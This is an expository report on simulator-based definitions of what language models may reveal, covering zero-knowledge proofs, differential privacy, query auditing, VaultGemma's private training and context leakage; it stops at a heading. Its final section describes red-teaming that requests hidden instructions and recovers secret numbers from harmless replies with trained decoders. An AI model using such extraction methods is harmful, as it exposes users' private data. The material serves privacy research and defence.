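# Simulator-based definitions of what a language model may reveal: secrets, dangerous knowledge and privacy

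## How cryptography defines revealing nothing

A simulator-based definition specifies what a system may reveal by comparing it with a second program, the simulator, which must imitate the system's outputs without having the protected knowledge. If the imitation is good enough, an observer gets nothing from the real system that the simulator could not have supplied. Cryptographers developed this approach in the 1980s for encrypted messages and mathematical proofs, but the comparison makes sense for any program that gives answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, hold a lot of information that someone wants withheld. Some of it is in the model's context, the text it receives when it runs, which includes instructions, documents, memories and messages. Some comes from training, such as personal records, copyrighted books, or laboratory know-how that would help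 a person make a biological weapon.

Developers mostly protect secrets, dangerous knowledge and private data without using simulators. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful or confidential. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Differential privacy guarantees that a program's outputs are almost equally likely whether or not its input included one unit of data, such as one person's record. Testers probe all of these with elicitation, which is any method of getting a model to reveal information that it holds but does not readily give. Refusal training in particular does not start from an exact statement of what must stay hidden. Instead, a developer collects examples of bad requests and later counts how many the model still answers. A simulator is one way to provide an exact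 statement.

### Encrypted messages

A cipher has semantic security if whatever someone can efficiently compute about a message with the encrypted text, they could also efficiently compute without it. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) gave this definition in *Probabilistic Encryption*. Their 1982 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, had opened with roughly the natural first attempt at a definition, that an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the message. Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It* that this requirement fails because the eavesdropper may already know something about the message, for example that it is in English, and no cipher can take that knowledge away.

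The definition needed this care because of partial leaks. Earlier public-key ciphers guaranteed only that recovering a whole message was hard, so they could still reveal part of it. Goldwasser and Micali mention a scheme for playing cards over the telephone in which a player could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden. If that bit gave a card's colour, the game would be unfair.

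Lindell gives the formal version with two algorithms. Algorithm A receives the encrypted message, the message's length, and any side information about the message that may have leaked in some other way. It then tries to compute some fact about the message. Algorithm A′ has the same task and receives everything except the encrypted message. The cipher is semantically secure if every efficient A has an efficient counterpart A′ such that, for every fact, every kind of side information and every distribution of messages,

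Pr(A is right) < Pr(A′ is right) + 1/p(n)

for every polynomial p, once the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) is large enough.

A′ has to match A without A's main input, so it creates a substitute. It generates a key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, gives the result to A, and outputs whatever A outputs. If A did noticeably worse on the encrypted zeros than on the encrypted message, A could be used to tell the two encryptions apart, which no efficient method can do for a good cipher. This is called simulation because A′ runs A on an imitation of its real input.

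A′ receives the message's length because this kind of encryption does not hide it. The length is permitted knowledge, which is this report's term for everything the simulator receives, and so for everything the real system may reveal.

### Proofs that convey only their conclusion

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, carried the idea over from single messages to conversations. They defined a zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true while conveying nothing else. The lecture slides of MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography* work through the standard example. Two numbers N and y are public, and the prover knows a square root of y modulo N: a number x such that x² and y leave the same remainder on division by N. Finding such a root is hard when nobody knows the factors of N. One round goes like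 this:

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends s = r².
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result b, which is 0 or 1.
3. The prover sends z = r if b is 0, and z = r·x if b is 1.
4. The verifier checks that z² equals s in the first case and s·y in the second.

A prover who could answer both possible challenges could divide one answer by the other to get a root of y. So if y has no root, a cheating prover fails each round at least half the time, and the chance of passing twenty rounds is at most about one in a million.

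To show that the verifier learns nothing about x, we construct the simulator. It picks b and z at random, then computes the s that makes the check succeed, s = z²/yᵇ. The triples (s, b, z) have exactly the same distribution as triples from the real exchange. Since anyone can produce them without knowing x, a transcript reveals nothing about x. A cheating prover can't use this method because he must send s before learning b.

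The discussion so far assumes that the verifier follows the protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues require that every efficient verifier, including one that departs from the protocol, have a simulator for everything it sees. They show why this is needed with a protocol for proving the opposite claim, that y has no square root modulo a number x. The verifier makes up a series of numbers, some of them squares and some of them squares multiplied by y, and the prover supports the claim by saying which are which. An honest verifier already knows every answer, so the replies are easy to simulate. But a dishonest verifier could include the number 42 without knowing whether it is a square modulo x. The prover's reply would tell it, and no known efficient simulator could have supplied that reply. A protocol can be harmless for the questions its designer had in mind and still reveal the answer to one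 the designer did not foresee, as can also happen when people experiment with a chatbot.

Their definition also gives the verifier an extra string H, which represents whatever it already knows about the statement or has learned in earlier conversations. The simulator receives H too. For every efficient verifier B′, there must be an efficient simulator M whose output M(x, H), where x is now the public statement, is indistinguishable from the view of B′ in its conversation with the real prover. Goldwasser and colleagues needed H to prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when it is repeated.

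### How close the imitation must be

"Indistinguishable" needs someone to do the distinguishing. Let Real stand for the distribution of what the verifier sees and Sim for the distribution of the simulator's output. A distinguisher D, which may be a person or a program, receives a sample from one of the two and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr(D(Real) = 1) − Pr(D(Sim) = 1)|.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the distinguisher a judge and define three versions of zero knowledge by limiting how much material the judge gets and how long the judge may study it.

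In the perfect version Real and Sim are the same distribution, as in the square-root example, and no amount of material or time helps.

The statistical version allows unlimited time but only a feasible number of samples. It requires a tiny total variation distance between Real and Sim. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It equals half the sum of |Pr(Real = a) − Pr(Sim = a)| over all outcomes a. For example, if we change the uniform distribution on n-bit strings so that the all-zeros string never occurs and the all-ones string occurs twice as often, the new distribution is at distance 2⁻ⁿ from the original. When n is large, a feasible number of samples will almost certainly not reveal the difference.

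The computational version also limits the judge's time, so two distributions can be indistinguishable even when they don't overlap. Under a given public key, for example, no ciphertext encrypts both 0 and 1, because the recipient has to be able to decrypt it. The total variation distance between encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 is therefore 1, the maximum, but no efficient program can tell them apart if the cipher is secure.

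If Real and Sim are equally likely beforehand, a distinguisher with advantage a can guess correctly which one it faces with probability 1/2 + a/2. Lindell derives the same expression in the security proof for another protocol. In cryptography, a shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length, so it stays negligible over any feasible number of repetitions. The advantage against a trained language model is unlikely to be nearly that small, so the definition has to state the number of questions explicitly.

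### A general form for language models

Put a language model in the place of the prover and anyone who asks it questions in the place of the verifier. The condition then becomes:

> For every value of the protected knowledge and every allowed sequence of questions q₁, …, qₖ, the model's k answers, taken together, must be within δ of the answers of a simulator that receives the same questions and only the permitted knowledge.

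"Within δ" means that no allowed distinguisher has an advantage greater than δ. If every distinguisher is allowed, δ bounds the total variation distance.

Nobody appears to have published the condition in this form for secrets, dangerous knowledge and personal data together. It combines narrower definitions. Differential privacy compares outputs with and without one person's data, definitions of deletion compare a system that has erased a record with one that never held it, and near access-freeness, a standard for copyright, compares a model with one that never saw a given text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), an observer sees k answers and picks the more likely value of a yes-or-no fact about the context. *NanoZK* (2026) contains nearly the same inequality between real and simulated outputs, but applies it to proofs that a provider ran a model correctly. Its guarantee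 protects the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and does not cover the content of the answers.

The simulator's answers cannot depend on the secret. So if the model's answers are within δ of the simulator's for each of two possible secrets, the model's answers under one secret are within 2δ of its answers under the other. An observer who thinks the two secrets equally likely therefore guesses the secret correctly with probability at most 1/2 + δ, however they analyze the answers.

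The general form leaves a lot open, and most of the argument in any application will be about how to fill it in.

The most important choice is what information the simulator receives. If it receives the secret itself, the condition is trivial, because even a model that prints the secret would pass. If it receives too little, a model has to be useless to pass. For example, there is no reason for an assistant to store its user's allergy if the allergy may not affect a recipe. When the protected material is a set of training data, the simulator can be a comparison model trained without that data. The rest of the comparison model's training data then determines what knowledge is permitted.

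Closeness can mean total variation distance, or a stricter measure that also limits how much more likely any single answer can become, however rare it is. The stricter measure matters when a rare answer would be catastrophic. If a model prints a full recipe for a pathogen once in ten thousand replies and the comparison model never would, the total variation distance between them can be only 0.0001 per reply.

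The condition also depends on who the distinguisher is. A customer who reads the text of one reply has far less information than a researcher who can see response times or the probability of each word, already knows some of the surrounding facts, and can base each question on the last answer.

The number of questions, k, also matters. A limit per conversation gives little protection if one person can open a thousand conversations, or if several people can pool their answers.

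### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has a user's diagnosis of coeliac disease in its memory, and the user's colleague asks it which of two restaurants the office should go to for lunch. With the diagnosis in its context, the assistant recommends restaurant A 60% of the time, perhaps because A has a gluten-free menu. A simulator without the diagnosis recommends A 50% of the time. For one answer, the total variation distance between the assistant's and the simulator's output distributions is 0.1.

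Before asking, the colleague thinks the assistant is equally likely to hold such a diagnosis or not. After one answer, the best rule is to guess "diagnosis" on hearing A and "no diagnosis" on hearing B. This rule is right in 60% of the cases with a diagnosis and 50% of the cases without one, so it is right 55% of the time overall, or 1/2 + 0.1/2, which is only slightly better than guessing without asking.

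The colleague can learn more by asking 100 times in fresh conversations, so that the answers are independent, and counting how often A comes up. A count of 56 or more favours the diagnosis. The count is that high about 82% of the time with the diagnosis in memory, and it is lower about 86% of the time without it. Averaged over both cases, the colleague is right about 84% of the time, and the distance between the two worlds has grown from 0.1 to nearly 0.7. With ten questions the colleague would be right 63% of the time, and with about 270, 95% of the time. Cryptographers call this adding up of small leaks composition. The simple bound on the distance after k questions is k times the distance for one answer, which is useless by ten questions because it has already reached 1, the largest possible distance. For independent answers with a small bias, the distance at first grows in proportion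 to the square root of k.

No single answer in this story mentions an illness. A filter that searched replies for the diagnosis would find nothing, and refusal training wouldn't prevent the leak, because a question about lunch is harmless. The simulator condition detects the leak, but to match the simulator exactly, the assistant would have to recommend A half the time, and the user with coeliac disease would eat worse. One could instead add "someone in the party prefers gluten-free food" to the permitted knowledge. The 60% might then be acceptable, because a simulator with that fact could produce it too.

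### What a model service may reveal

Permitted knowledge is easier to judge when it is written as a list, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) provides one. The system lets a company that sells access to a language model prove to customers that it ran the advertised model, without disclosing how the model works. Its zero-knowledge condition must therefore specify what the simulator may see.

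| The simulator receives | The simulator must do without |
|---|---|
| The request and the visible response | Hidden prompts and the text of hidden reasoning |
| Usage counts, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens (word fragments) | The weights |
| Finish reason, errors, cache hits, service tier, backend fingerprint, timing of the ordinary text stream | The model's depth, width, internal structure and number formats |
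| A public commitment to the model, notices of updates, size limits, refusal rules, a log of outages | The values computed inside the model, including its scores for each possible next token |

Song treats the visible response, the first entry on the permitted list, as public because the proof is meant to add nothing to what the customer already sees. The proof is therefore still zero-knowledge even if the response recites the hidden prompt. A definition of what a model may say has to take the response off the permitted list and require the simulator to produce it, which is much harder. The length of the hidden reasoning is also on the list because commercial services already show it on the bill.

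Song also describes a leak that resembles the restaurant example on a far smaller scale. A proof might occasionally fail because rounding errors in an honest computation exceed the tolerance. These failures depend on values hidden inside the model, so no simulator can reproduce them, and each one leaks information. If 2⁻²⁰ of responses fail, roughly one in a million, an attacker who sends 2²⁰ requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, while the simulated service would show none. Song argues that recording these failures in the public outage log would not help, because the log would then depend on the secret. The remedy is to design the system so that failures depend only on public information. For the rest of the system, the statistical distance between real and simulated proofs in the theorem is about 2⁻⁸⁸ over the lifetime of the service, with further terms for the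 underlying ciphers, the setup and component faults. Constructing the simulator for one version of the software is still an open problem.

### When nobody can build the simulator

Less has been proved about the content of a model's conversation. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc treat a language model as the prover and a person with limited time as the verifier, and ask when the person can trust the model's claim after a series of spot checks. They show that ending the conversation early, once enough checks have passed, preserves zero knowledge for a verifier who follows the rules, provided the longer conversation already had it. They do not construct a simulator for dialogue with a model. They acknowledge that the property holds only vacuously in their examples, checking a conference timetable and checking a matrix product, because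 an honest prover reveals nothing that the verifier could not have computed alone.

Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025) weakens the requirement that a simulator exist. Under the classical definition, a zero-knowledge proof cannot both consist of a single message and completely rule out proofs of false statements. Ilango's version requires only that a chosen logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, have no short proof that the simulator does not exist. The construction has no simulator, but the logical system cannot efficiently prove this. The result rests on conjectures in complexity theory and cryptography. The weaker definition still protects against an attack if the axioms yield a short proof that a simulator would make it fail. If that attack succeeded, its success would complete a short proof that there is no simulator, and no such proof exists, so the attack fails.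 In Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography*, Ilango said that such a system is "basically secure for all practical purposes".

Ilango's version gives a narrower guarantee than a simulator does. A simulator covers every use an observer might make of what they see, including uses nobody has thought of. Ilango's version covers attacks for which someone can write down a test of success, which cryptographers call game-based security. Much of the evidence about language models also comes from specifying an attack and counting how often it works. But Ilango can argue from the missing simulator that whole classes of attack fail, and nobody has a comparable argument for a trained network, so a low success rate for one attack on a network is evidence only about that attack.

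## Statistical databases and differentially private training

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal for statistical databases such as censuses: access to the database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali proposed almost the same goal for encrypted messages. Under Dalenius's goal, a simulator with all of an adversary's outside knowledge but no access to the database must be able to learn as much about every person as the adversary can. Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this goal, and proposed a weaker one that some developers now apply when training language models.

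### Why useful statistics can always reveal something

Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary who knows that the radio interviewer Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height. A simulator with the same hint but no database learns very little. The adversary succeeds even if Terry Gross's record is not in the database, so she could not have protected herself by staying out of it.

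It is tempting to reply that such hints are rare. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that one exists for any database that gives useful answers, under mild technical conditions. They construct the hint like this:

1. A useful database gives answers that its users could not have predicted. Write those answers as a string of bits, w.
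2. Someone who can see the raw data picks a secret y about an individual.
3. They condense w into a string r, as long as y, that looks random to anyone who doesn't know w.
4. They release the hint y ⊕ r, which is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1.
5. A user of the database knows w, so they can compute r and flip the same bits back.

For example, if the secret is 1011 and the answers condense to 0110, the hint is 1101. The useful answers are in effect the key to a perfect cipher, and everyone who uses the database can recover 1011 by combining them with the hint. Without the answers, as in the simulator's case, 1101 is indistinguishable from four coin tosses.

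The proof requires w to have slightly more than three times as many bits of unpredictability as the secret has bits. It also assumes that the database does not already leak such secrets to people without a hint. Under these conditions, the adversary almost always succeeds and the simulator almost never does. The result still holds when the answers are noisy, as long as they stay close to the true ones, because error-correcting codes let the user recover the same r from slightly different versions of w.

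Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", since whoever writes the hint has to know the raw data. They conclude only that no useful database can guarantee privacy against every kind of outside knowledge its users might have. They do not claim that databases usually reveal people's private information.

This result doesn't apply to encryption because the intended recipient has a decryption key and the eavesdropper doesn't, so a ciphertext can be useful to the recipient but not to the eavesdropper. A public database or a language model that answers the public has no such key, and its user and its adversary may be the same person.

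### Comparing with a database that lacks one record

With differential privacy, Dwork replaced the world without a database by one in which the database lacks a single person's record. A randomized program K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

The 2006 definition has δ = 0. The simulator is K run without the person's record, and its permitted knowledge includes everyone else's complete records. Each person has a different simulator, and the inequality has to hold for every person.

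Terry Gross's height can still be revealed under this definition, but her record won't be the reason. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover her, the chance of refusal is almost the same whether or not she took part.

If ε is 0, the condition only limits the total variation distance between the two output distributions to at most δ. That alone is too weak for a database. *Towards Privacy for Social Networks* (Gehrke, Lui and Pass, 2011) gives the example of a program that picks one row at random and publishes it in full. With 1,000 people in the database, removing any one of them moves the output distribution by only 0.001, yet the program exposes somebody every time it runs. The multiplicative bound e^ε on its own excludes this program, because an output that shows your record has probability 0 when your record is absent, and any multiple of 0 is still 0. Adding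 δ allows such outputs with probability up to δ, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The parameter ε is easier to judge as a limit on guessing. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that your record is in the database or not, then sees the output. With δ = 0, these are the limits:

| ε | Largest factor by which your record can change the probability of an output | Observer's best chance of guessing whether your record is there |
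|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A program can achieve a given ε by adding noise in proportion to the largest effect that one person can have on the answer. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have coeliac disease. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10, and it is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. A national health service would need no more noise than a village clinic, so differential privacy suits statistics about large populations.

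The guarantee weakens with every answer. If someone asks for the same count 20 times and averages the replies, the typical error falls from about 10 to about 2.5. The simplest composition rule adds up the values of ε, so 20 answers at 0.1 give a total of 2. This rule holds even if each question depends on earlier answers. Under sharper rules, the total grows more nearly with the square root of the number of answers, in exchange for a small δ. Whoever runs the database has to set a limit on the total and stop answering, or add more noise, when it is reached. As Dwork points out, a table that puts each patient under exactly one diagnosis uses no more of this total than a single count, however many diagnoses it lists, because one patient affects only one cell.

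The protection also weakens for groups. If c people's records change together, the largest factor becomes e^(εc). At ε = 0.1, that is about 1.6 for a family of five and about 22,000 for a hundred people. This weakening is deliberate, because the database would have nothing to report if the data of large groups could not affect the output.

### When friends' records give a person away

Letting the simulator have everyone else's records is harmless if those records reveal little about you. Gehrke and colleagues describe a social network in which they reveal a great deal. It consists of cliques of 200 people, and at least 80% of each clique supports the same party, Democratic or Republican. A program publishes the share of Democrats in each clique with enough noise for ε = 0.1. One person can change the share by 0.5 percentage points, so the noise has a scale of 0.5/0.1 = 5 percentage points.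 In a clique that is 80% Democratic, this noise pushes the published share below 50% only about once in 800 times. Anyone who knows which clique you belong to can therefore guess your party correctly about 80% of the time.

The program is still differentially private, because a simulator with your 199 friends' records could make the same guess. You have almost no reason to withhold your own answer, since the program could guess it from your friends' answers anyway.

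Zero-knowledge privacy, which Gehrke and colleagues propose as an alternative, gives the simulator less information. The simulator receives the adversary's outside information and a summary computed from k random rows of the database, with the row of the person under attack blanked out. For every adversary who uses the real database, there must be a simulator that produces each output with the same probability to within a factor of e^ε. If k is the size of the whole database, this definition is equivalent to differential privacy, up to a factor of 2 in ε. If k is 0, the simulator receives nothing from the database, so the database can't release anything useful. For values of k in between, the database may reveal roughly what a survey of k people would.

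In a network of a million people, the sample size k could be the square root, 1,000. A random sample of that size has an 18% chance of including anyone from a given clique of 200. The simulator therefore usually has no information about how your friends vote, but the published table shows it clearly, so the table fails the definition.

The stricter standard reduces accuracy. With ε = 0.1, a differentially private average of a yes-or-no answer over a million people is off by about a thousandth of a percentage point. One way to achieve zero-knowledge privacy is to draw a random sample of 1,000 people and run the differentially private program only on the sample. Sampling error is then up to about 1.6 points and the noise adds about 1 more, which is accurate enough for an opinion poll. The method is no use for studying rare conditions or anything else a small survey would miss.

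The definition can also be too strict. A program that adds enough noise to protect all 200 members of a clique together still fails the definition once the network is large enough, and Gehrke and colleagues accept that this is more protection than the example needs. They defend the stricter requirement by arguing that real social groups have no fixed size and that friends of friends can also reveal information about a person. The sample may also contain something sensitive, and its right size depends on how closely the records in the database are related.

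### When the refusal is the answer

A database could instead give exact answers and refuse the questions that would reveal too much. This resembles refusal training, and it has a flaw that database researchers found long before chatbots. Shmatikov presents an example due to Kobbi Nissim in the lecture slides *Query Auditing*. In a concrete version, the database holds the bonuses of three employees, in thousands of dollars. An auditor, a program that checks every question, refuses whenever the true answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's exact bonus.

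You ask for the sum of the three bonuses, and the database returns 15. You then ask for the largest bonus, and the auditor refuses.

If the largest bonus were $7,000, you wouldn't know who received it or how the other two divided the remaining $8,000, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The same is true of any other amount above $5,000. The largest bonus can't be below $5,000, because the three bonuses add up to $15,000. Only a largest bonus of $5,000 would reveal what anyone received, because all three would then have to be equal. You can therefore infer from the refusal that each employee received exactly $5,000.

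A refusal can also reveal values when combined with a later answer. In another example, each value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within 1. You ask for the sum of the first two values and the auditor refuses, so both must be near 0 or both near 100. You then ask for the sum of the second and third, and the database returns 50. The second value can't be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50.

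Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed the remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The auditor decides whether to answer a new question from the questions and answers so far, without looking at the data needed to answer it. Anyone with the same transcript could predict the decision, so a simulator can reproduce every refusal and the refusals convey nothing new. In the bonus example, the transcript shows that the three bonuses sum to 15. If each were 5, disclosing the largest would reveal all three, so the auditor must always refuse that question, even when the true bonuses are 2, 4 and 9 and the answer would be harmless.

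Such caution can stop a database from answering at all. Suppose you ask how many of two employees are on sick leave. An answer of 2 would reveal that both are, so an auditor that ignores the data has to refuse this count and, for the same reason, every other count of this kind. Shmatikov notes that this difficulty with yes-or-no data suggests letting the auditor look at the actual values, but then its refusals can again leak information about them. Adding noise avoids the dilemma because a noisy count doesn't reveal anyone's status with certainty. A chatbot's refusals are also outputs that can leak information. If a chatbot declines to discuss a merger only when its hidden instructions mention one, its refusal confirms the merger.

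### How a language model gives away its training data

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, even when no one is attacking them. Researchers measure this in several ways.

An extraction test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether the model's continuation matches the original text. A membership test is used to infer whether a particular text was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts it better than comparable text that was not. The limits in the table of ε values above apply directly to membership tests.

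Auditors plant artificial records, called canaries, in some training runs and check whether testers can tell from the finished model which canaries were included. If a developer claims ε = 2 with a negligible δ, testers should be right at most 88% of the time about canaries that had an even chance of inclusion. If they are reliably right 95% of the time, the claim is false. Help Net Security's *New observational auditing framework takes aim at machine learning privacy leaks* reports that the engineering work needed to change a training dataset slowed the adoption of such audits for large systems.

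Differentially private training aims at a bound that covers all attacks, including those that no tester has tried. The usual method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes the ordinary training loop. Training normally adjusts a model's weights in the direction, called the gradient, that improves its predictions on a batch of examples. The private version works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, including each example with a small fixed probability.
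2. Compute the gradient separately for each example.
3. Clip every gradient that is longer than a limit C down to length C. With C = 1, for instance, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C to every coordinate.
5. Update the weights with the result, and keep a running account of the total privacy loss.

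Clipping prevents any example from shifting the sum by more than C, just as the limit of 1 did for the hospital's count. The noise can then hide the example's presence. The random batches also help because an adversary can't tell which steps used a given example, or whether any did.

The guarantee applies to the finished weights, and so to everything that anyone computes from them. A user can send a million prompts, or download the weights and study them for years, and ε stays the same. This is a big advantage over a database that answers queries one by one, where queries have to be counted because each answer uses some of the privacy budget.

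Many developers use differential privacy only during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on specialized data. This protects the fine-tuning data, but the model can still reproduce whatever it memorized from the web beforehand.

### VaultGemma

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model from Google. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. They trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models, with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

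Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Batches have to be this large because of the noise. Its standard deviation is 0.61 times C in each coordinate, and over a billion coordinates this makes the noise vector about 19,000 times as long as the largest contribution from any one sequence. With a thousand sequences per batch, the noise would drown out everything they had in common. Sinha and colleagues shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for larger batches.

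The guarantee protects individual sequences, which do not correspond neatly to documents, let alone to people. A long document spans several sequences, and short documents share one. The sampling procedure could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, the group bound raises ε from 2 to 14, and the limiting factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The real leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer usefully limits it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the vocabulary of word fragments, which comes from a tokenizer built without differential privacy.

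The published ε and δ would not, by themselves, rule out a program that prints one random training sequence in full. Thirteen trillion tokens would fill about 13 billion sequences, so the program would print any given sequence with a probability of about one in 13 billion, which is below the δ of about one in 9 billion. Clipping and Gaussian noise don't fail in this way, since they also satisfy the inequality with a much smaller δ at a somewhat larger ε, so the protection comes from the method as much as from the two published parameters.

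Sinha and colleagues also ran an extraction test on about a million training samples. They gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its next 50 with the original, counting a continuation as approximately memorized if it differed by no more than 10%. Gemma 3 and every earlier Gemma model showed some memorization, but VaultGemma showed none, exact or approximate. This test alone does not rule out a memorization rate of three per million, which would be tens of thousands of sequences in the full dataset, or extraction with a cleverer prompt. The formal guarantee covers both cases for any passage that occurs only once in the training data.

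### What private training costs

Differentially private training makes a model much less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer and non-private model of the same size, and with the larger GPT-2 model from 2019. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested the same models for factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles on given topics, then used a second model to split the articles into individual claims and check each claim against the real article. All scores in the table are percentages.

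| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

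Gemma 3's newer training recipe may account for part of the gap. But Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data as VaultGemma and about twice the parameters, also scored about 50% on both sets of articles. The Wikipedia articles in the science test date from after 2020, so VaultGemma was probably trained on them and GPT-2 can't have been, yet the two models were about equally accurate.

Differential privacy is meant to suppress facts that occur only once or twice in the training data, so some loss of knowledge is intended. But Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more of the possible next words, and the model states something false in place of the missing fact. This is expected under a simulator-based definition, because a private model has to behave much like one that never saw the fact, and such a model will often guess when asked about it.

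Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on articles about AI products that appeared after its original training. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about those topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the figure to 37.7%. Differentially private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, the latter no better than before. Human raters also found more unsupported claims from the ε = 16 model than from the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

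They also tested how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it, by training a small GPT-2 model on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y". Some facts occurred once per pass through the data and others up to 60 times. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that occurred 60 times per pass, or 900 times over all of training. The number of repetitions needed depends on the batch size and the amount of noise, so other private models may need fewer, and VaultGemma did learn some general knowledge at ε = 2. But a hospital fine-tuning a model on a few thousand records is closer to the small experiment than to VaultGemma.

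### Secrets with many copies and facts with many sources

Because the guarantee applies to single units of training data, it protects a secret only if few units contain it. Suppose forty leaked emails in the training data mention an unannounced merger. The simulator for each email has access to the other thirty-nine, so the model can learn about the merger from what the emails have in common and still be differentially private. The same is true of a person whose home address appears on fifty web pages. Removing duplicates before training helps with exact copies, but not when forty people describe the same thing in their own words.

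The guarantee also does not cover data that reaches the model after training. If a user pastes a medical record into the context, the model can repeat it in full unless the developer adds a separate form of privacy at run time. Removing something that a finished model has already learned requires a different method, unlearning.

Differential privacy suits dangerous knowledge even less well. If hundreds of papers describe how to grow a certain pathogen, the method is the kind of general knowledge that differential privacy is meant to preserve. This is useful in statistics, where a medical database is supposed to reveal that a drug works or that a habit causes cancer. A private model might have more trouble learning a rare laboratory trick that only one paper describes, but the noise would affect a rare, harmless fact in the same way, because it doesn't depend on what a text is about. A simulator-based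 definition can prevent a model from revealing a widely known method only if the simulator lacks every source that teaches it, and someone first has to decide which sources those are.

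## A secret number in an assistant's context

An assistant that handles someone's email and calendar may have passwords, account numbers and health records in its context, where differentially private training does not protect them. Developers usually add an instruction to keep such information private, and testers check whether the model ever states it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues ran this check on eight commercial models. They put a secret number in each model's instructions and asked for it directly 160 times in all, in requests ranging from a polite question to a demand for the full hidden instructions. No model disclosed a secret. They then recovered many of the secrets from the same models' answers to harmless requests, such as one for twenty random numbers.

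### The guessing game

Fairoze and colleagues measure the leak with a predicate inference game. A predicate is a yes-or-no fact about the context, such as whether a PIN starts with 7 or whether the user's stored memories mention a pregnancy. The game has three steps:

1. A challenger picks a model and a context, and keeps the context hidden.
2. The attacker sends k prompts from an allowed set, one at a time, and reads the replies. Each prompt may depend on earlier replies.
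3. The attacker guesses whether the fact is true.

The attacker sees only text, as an ordinary customer would, but can buy access to the same model and practise on it beforehand. The attacker writes some contexts in which the fact is true and some in which it is false, sends the prompts, and estimates how likely each reply is in each case. During the game, the best strategy is to multiply the probabilities of the k replies in each case and guess the case with the larger product.

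Whole replies are too varied to tabulate, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models, called decoders, to read replies and predict the secret digit by digit. For each model and each length of secret, they drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten replies per secret to each of 18 harmless prompts. They tested the decoders on a tenth of the secrets, held out from training. To check that the decoders weren't exploiting a flaw in the procedure, they also trained copies on data with the secrets shuffled, and these did no better than chance.

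A successful decoder rules out a good simulator. The earlier limit on an observer's chance of guessing correctly was 1/2 + δ for two possible secrets, and it becomes 1/10,000 + δ for 10,000 equally likely PINs. So a decoder that recovers 82% of PINs shows that δ is at least about 0.82 for the answers it read. A decoder's failure is much weaker evidence that δ is small, because someone may train a better one.

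### What the decoders recovered

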